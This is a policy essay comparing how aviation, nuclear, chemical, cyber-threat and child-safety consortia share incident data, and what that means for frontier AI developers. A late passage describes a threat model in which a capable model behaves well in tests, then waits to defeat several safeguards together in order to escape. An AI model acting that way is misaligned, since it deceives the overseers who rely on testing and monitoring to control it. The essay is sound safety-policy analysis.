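Certification became compulsory in 2005, so researchers could compare the change in members' safety records with the change in non-members'. For example, if serious accidents fell from four to three per 100 plants among members and from three to two among non-members, researchers using this method would attribute none of the improvement to certification, because both groups improved by the same amount.

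Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* likewise found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare enough that a study of 1,136 facilities could miss a small benefit, but the results do not support the idea that auditors alone can make a weak programme effective.

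The content of the codes may explain the disappointing results. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what regulation required in 1988, but by 2002, as the law became stricter, only 25% did. An auditor who checks that a company follows such a code is mostly checking that it obeys the law. Audits under the White House accord, which lets companies define their own controls, could have the same weakness.

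### Automated warnings about cyberattacks

Exchanging warnings is closer to what AI developers do today. In 2016 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a computer that hackers use, between companies and government agencies within moments. Other members can then block that address.

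The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security, gives these yearly figures:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
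| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators shared grew almost tenfold in 2024, although the service had about a third as many participants as in 2020. Most of the increase came from a single private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all members. Without it, the total would have been at most about 2.3 million. Sharing had collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million indicators, stopped taking part.

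None of these figures measures safety. Ten million indicators could stop many attacks, or most could be addresses that hackers abandoned weeks ago. In an earlier audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress on information quality even as participation grew. For the 2025 audit, officials asked 135 participants for their views. The ten who replied found the service useful, but members who valued it were probably more likely to reply.

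Participants pay nothing, have no duty to contribute and receive the same indicators whether or not they send any. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts free-riding under these conditions. The service's reliance on one or two large contributors is consistent with that prediction, though CISA's weak recruitment was also a factor. The law behind the service may have done more good than the service itself. CyberScoop reports that many industry groups care more about the law's legal protection for companies that share information directly with one another than about the service.

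### Lantern and child abuse online

Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, comes closer to measuring results. The coalition is a group of technology companies that fights online child sexual abuse. Offenders often approach a child on one platform, move the conversation to another and take payment through a third, so each company sees only part of the crime.

When a company finds abuse on its own service, it can send the other members a "signal", such as a web link, an account name or a hash (a digital fingerprint of an image). The recipients can act only after they investigate and find a violation of their own rules. In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was trading abuse material. Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, used them to find a network of 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases. Block closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities,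 and police later made several arrests.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* states that 31 companies belonged to the Lantern programme at the end of 2025 and that members shared 983,602 signals that year. Members reported that these signals led them to act against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web links and 17,778 images, videos or other pieces of content. These counts exclude any action already taken by the company that sent the signal, so they measure what sharing added. They are also minimums, because members do not have to report results.

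As with the cyber service, a minority of members supplies the information. Fifteen of the 31 companies shared signals in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, noted that a company needs staff to act on signals and doesn't have to act on them.

It is also hard to judge such a programme by its activity. In its 2024 annual report, the Tech Coalition counted 100,000 accounts that members had acted against. The number fell by more than two-thirds in 2025, while the volume of signals grew. Abuse might have declined, offenders might have become better at hiding, or members might have counted differently. The coalition mentions changes in how companies track results and old signals about activity that recipients had already dealt with. It also mentions a fall in signals about accounts, which made up less than 1% of all signals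 in 2025.

Nobody knows how many children Lantern protected, since a banned offender can open a new account and the programme has no comparison group. Even so, its reports are more informative than anything the Frontier Model Forum has published about its own information exchange.

### How the cases compare

The table lists the conditions that seem to matter most. The entries on reputation and the competitive value of information are judgements, since nobody has measured either on a common scale.

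| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Cyber-threat sharing | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency of accidents** | Fatal accidents rare, incidents common | Meltdowns very rare, shutdowns once common | Serious accidents regular, emissions constant | Attacks constant | Abuse constant |
| **Competitive value of the information** | Low | Low, little competition between utilities | Moderate | Low for most members | Low |
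| **Shared reputation** | Strong | Very strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
| **Sanctions** | Closer inspection by the FAA | Peer pressure, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Almost none at first, outside certification from 2005 | None | Yearly compliance review, no duty to act on signals |
| **Regulator in the background** | Yes, and it helps run CAST | Yes, with power to close plants | Yes, but separate from the programme | A government agency runs the service but does not police members | Criminal law, but no regulator in the programme |
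| **Measured result** | Fatality risk down 83% in ten years, CAST's share unknown | Unplanned shutdowns down about 90%, INPO's share unknown | Pollution no better or worse, accidents possibly fewer, no clear effect of certification | Volume only | About 77,000 enforcement actions in 2025, effect on abuse unknown |

Aviation and nuclear power had the largest improvements, and both had a strong regulator that used or supported the cooperative body's findings. Five cases are too few to prove that this caused the improvements. The same regulators also improved safety in other ways, so strong regulation might explain both the good results and the willingness to cooperate. The chemical industry had a strong shared reputation and regular accidents to learn from, yet members of its cooperative body did not improve their pollution records faster than non-members. A shared reputation therefore does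 not seem to be enough without sanctions.

King and Lenox reached a similar view when they compared Responsible Care with INPO. They suggested that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but can see what its members do. They also noted that INPO had fewer members to supervise and that regulation had reduced economic competition among them.

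### Which conditions AI developers meet

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and they largely share a reputation. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry. After Deepwater Horizon, the oil spill commission similarly wrote that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). AI companies should therefore have a reason to help and press their weakest competitors to improve safety. The chemical industry's experience suggests that they may be tempted to spend the effort on public relations instead.

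AI developers differ most from the companies in the successful cases because their knowledge has more competitive value. A utility in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to maintain a pump, but an AI developer that warns others about a dangerous capability can reveal its own progress. Information about jailbreaks and attempts to steal models is less sensitive, so an exchange for it could work much like Lantern. Trout also finds that the race for market share and the spillovers from safety research lead developers to invest too little in safety. Limited competition helped nuclear operators avoid this underinvestment.

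AI developers have few ways to sanction one another, and the White House accord sets no penalties. No US agency can order a developer to switch off a frontier model as the NRC can order a company to shut down a reactor. In this respect, the current arrangements look more like Responsible Care in the 1990s than like INPO.

Trout proposes that governments require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want the insurer to inspect them strictly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The nuclear example makes the idea credible, but an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy. If the limit is $10 billion and an accident could do $1 trillion of damage, the premium reflects about 1%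 of the harm. Insurance would not compensate anyone for the very largest disasters, because neither the insurer nor the claimants would survive.

Outsiders also lack data. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because US law required every large chemical plant to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. They remarked that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries, and AI is currently one of them. If every frontier developer had to report the same kinds of incident, including those that harmed nobody, researchers could compare consortium members with non-members.

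### Learning when the first failure may be the last

The greatest difference between aviation and frontier AI is how much people in each field can learn from failure. CAST's cost figures imply that US airlines made nearly 12 million flights a year. At that rate, a regulator would need about three months, or three million flights, without a fatal accident to rule out with 95% confidence a fatal accident rate as high as one per million flights.

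A developer would need about 250 years without an AI catastrophe to rule out a 0.1% chance of one per month. Five developers with the same risk could pool their records and do it in 50 years, but by then they would have replaced their models many times. A few years without a catastrophe therefore provide almost no evidence about a hazard of this size. A catastrophe may also leave nobody alive to write the kind of report that CAST's analysts studied.

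The nuclear industry also has to prevent accidents that almost never happen, and probabilistic risk assessment partly solves the problem of estimating their risk. Engineers work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. Suppose a reactor loses its main cooling once in ten years, the backup then fails one time in a thousand, and the containment building then fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, a large release of radiation should happen about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often the main cooling and its backup fail from years of tests and minor faults, without waiting for a disaster.

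AI developers can do some of this, such as measuring how often a monitor misses a forbidden action or how often an agent gets out of a test environment. Anthropic's review of its test runs in 2026 shows that companies find such events when they look. But unlike a faulty pump, a capable model trying to escape might wait until it could defeat several safeguards together. The failure rates developers had measured for each safeguard separately would then greatly understate the danger. The model might also behave well in every test until that moment, so developers would have no near misses to pool.

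Aviation's methods therefore suit some AI hazards much better than others. Jailbreaks, fraud, leaks of private data and agents that delete the wrong files happen often, do limited damage each time and leave records. A consortium could study them as CAST studied landings, and measure whether they became rarer. The same work would help prevent a loss of control over AI only to the extent that these smaller failures resemble it.

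CAST's first team needed about a year to analyse one type of accident, and aircraft changed little in that time. In Gan's main scenario, the entire takeoff period lasts 18 months, so by the time a joint team understood how one model had failed, its members might be using a far more capable one. A common limit on the speed of development would make sharing incidents more useful, partly by giving such a team more time.

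CAST, INPO and Responsible Care each began after one or more disasters had frightened their industries. Barnett and King note that a crisis often brings rivals together to regulate themselves, but an AI consortium cannot safely wait for one. AI developers would have to accept inspections and sanctions because of accidents that have so far done little harm, while each still expects to gain by moving fast.
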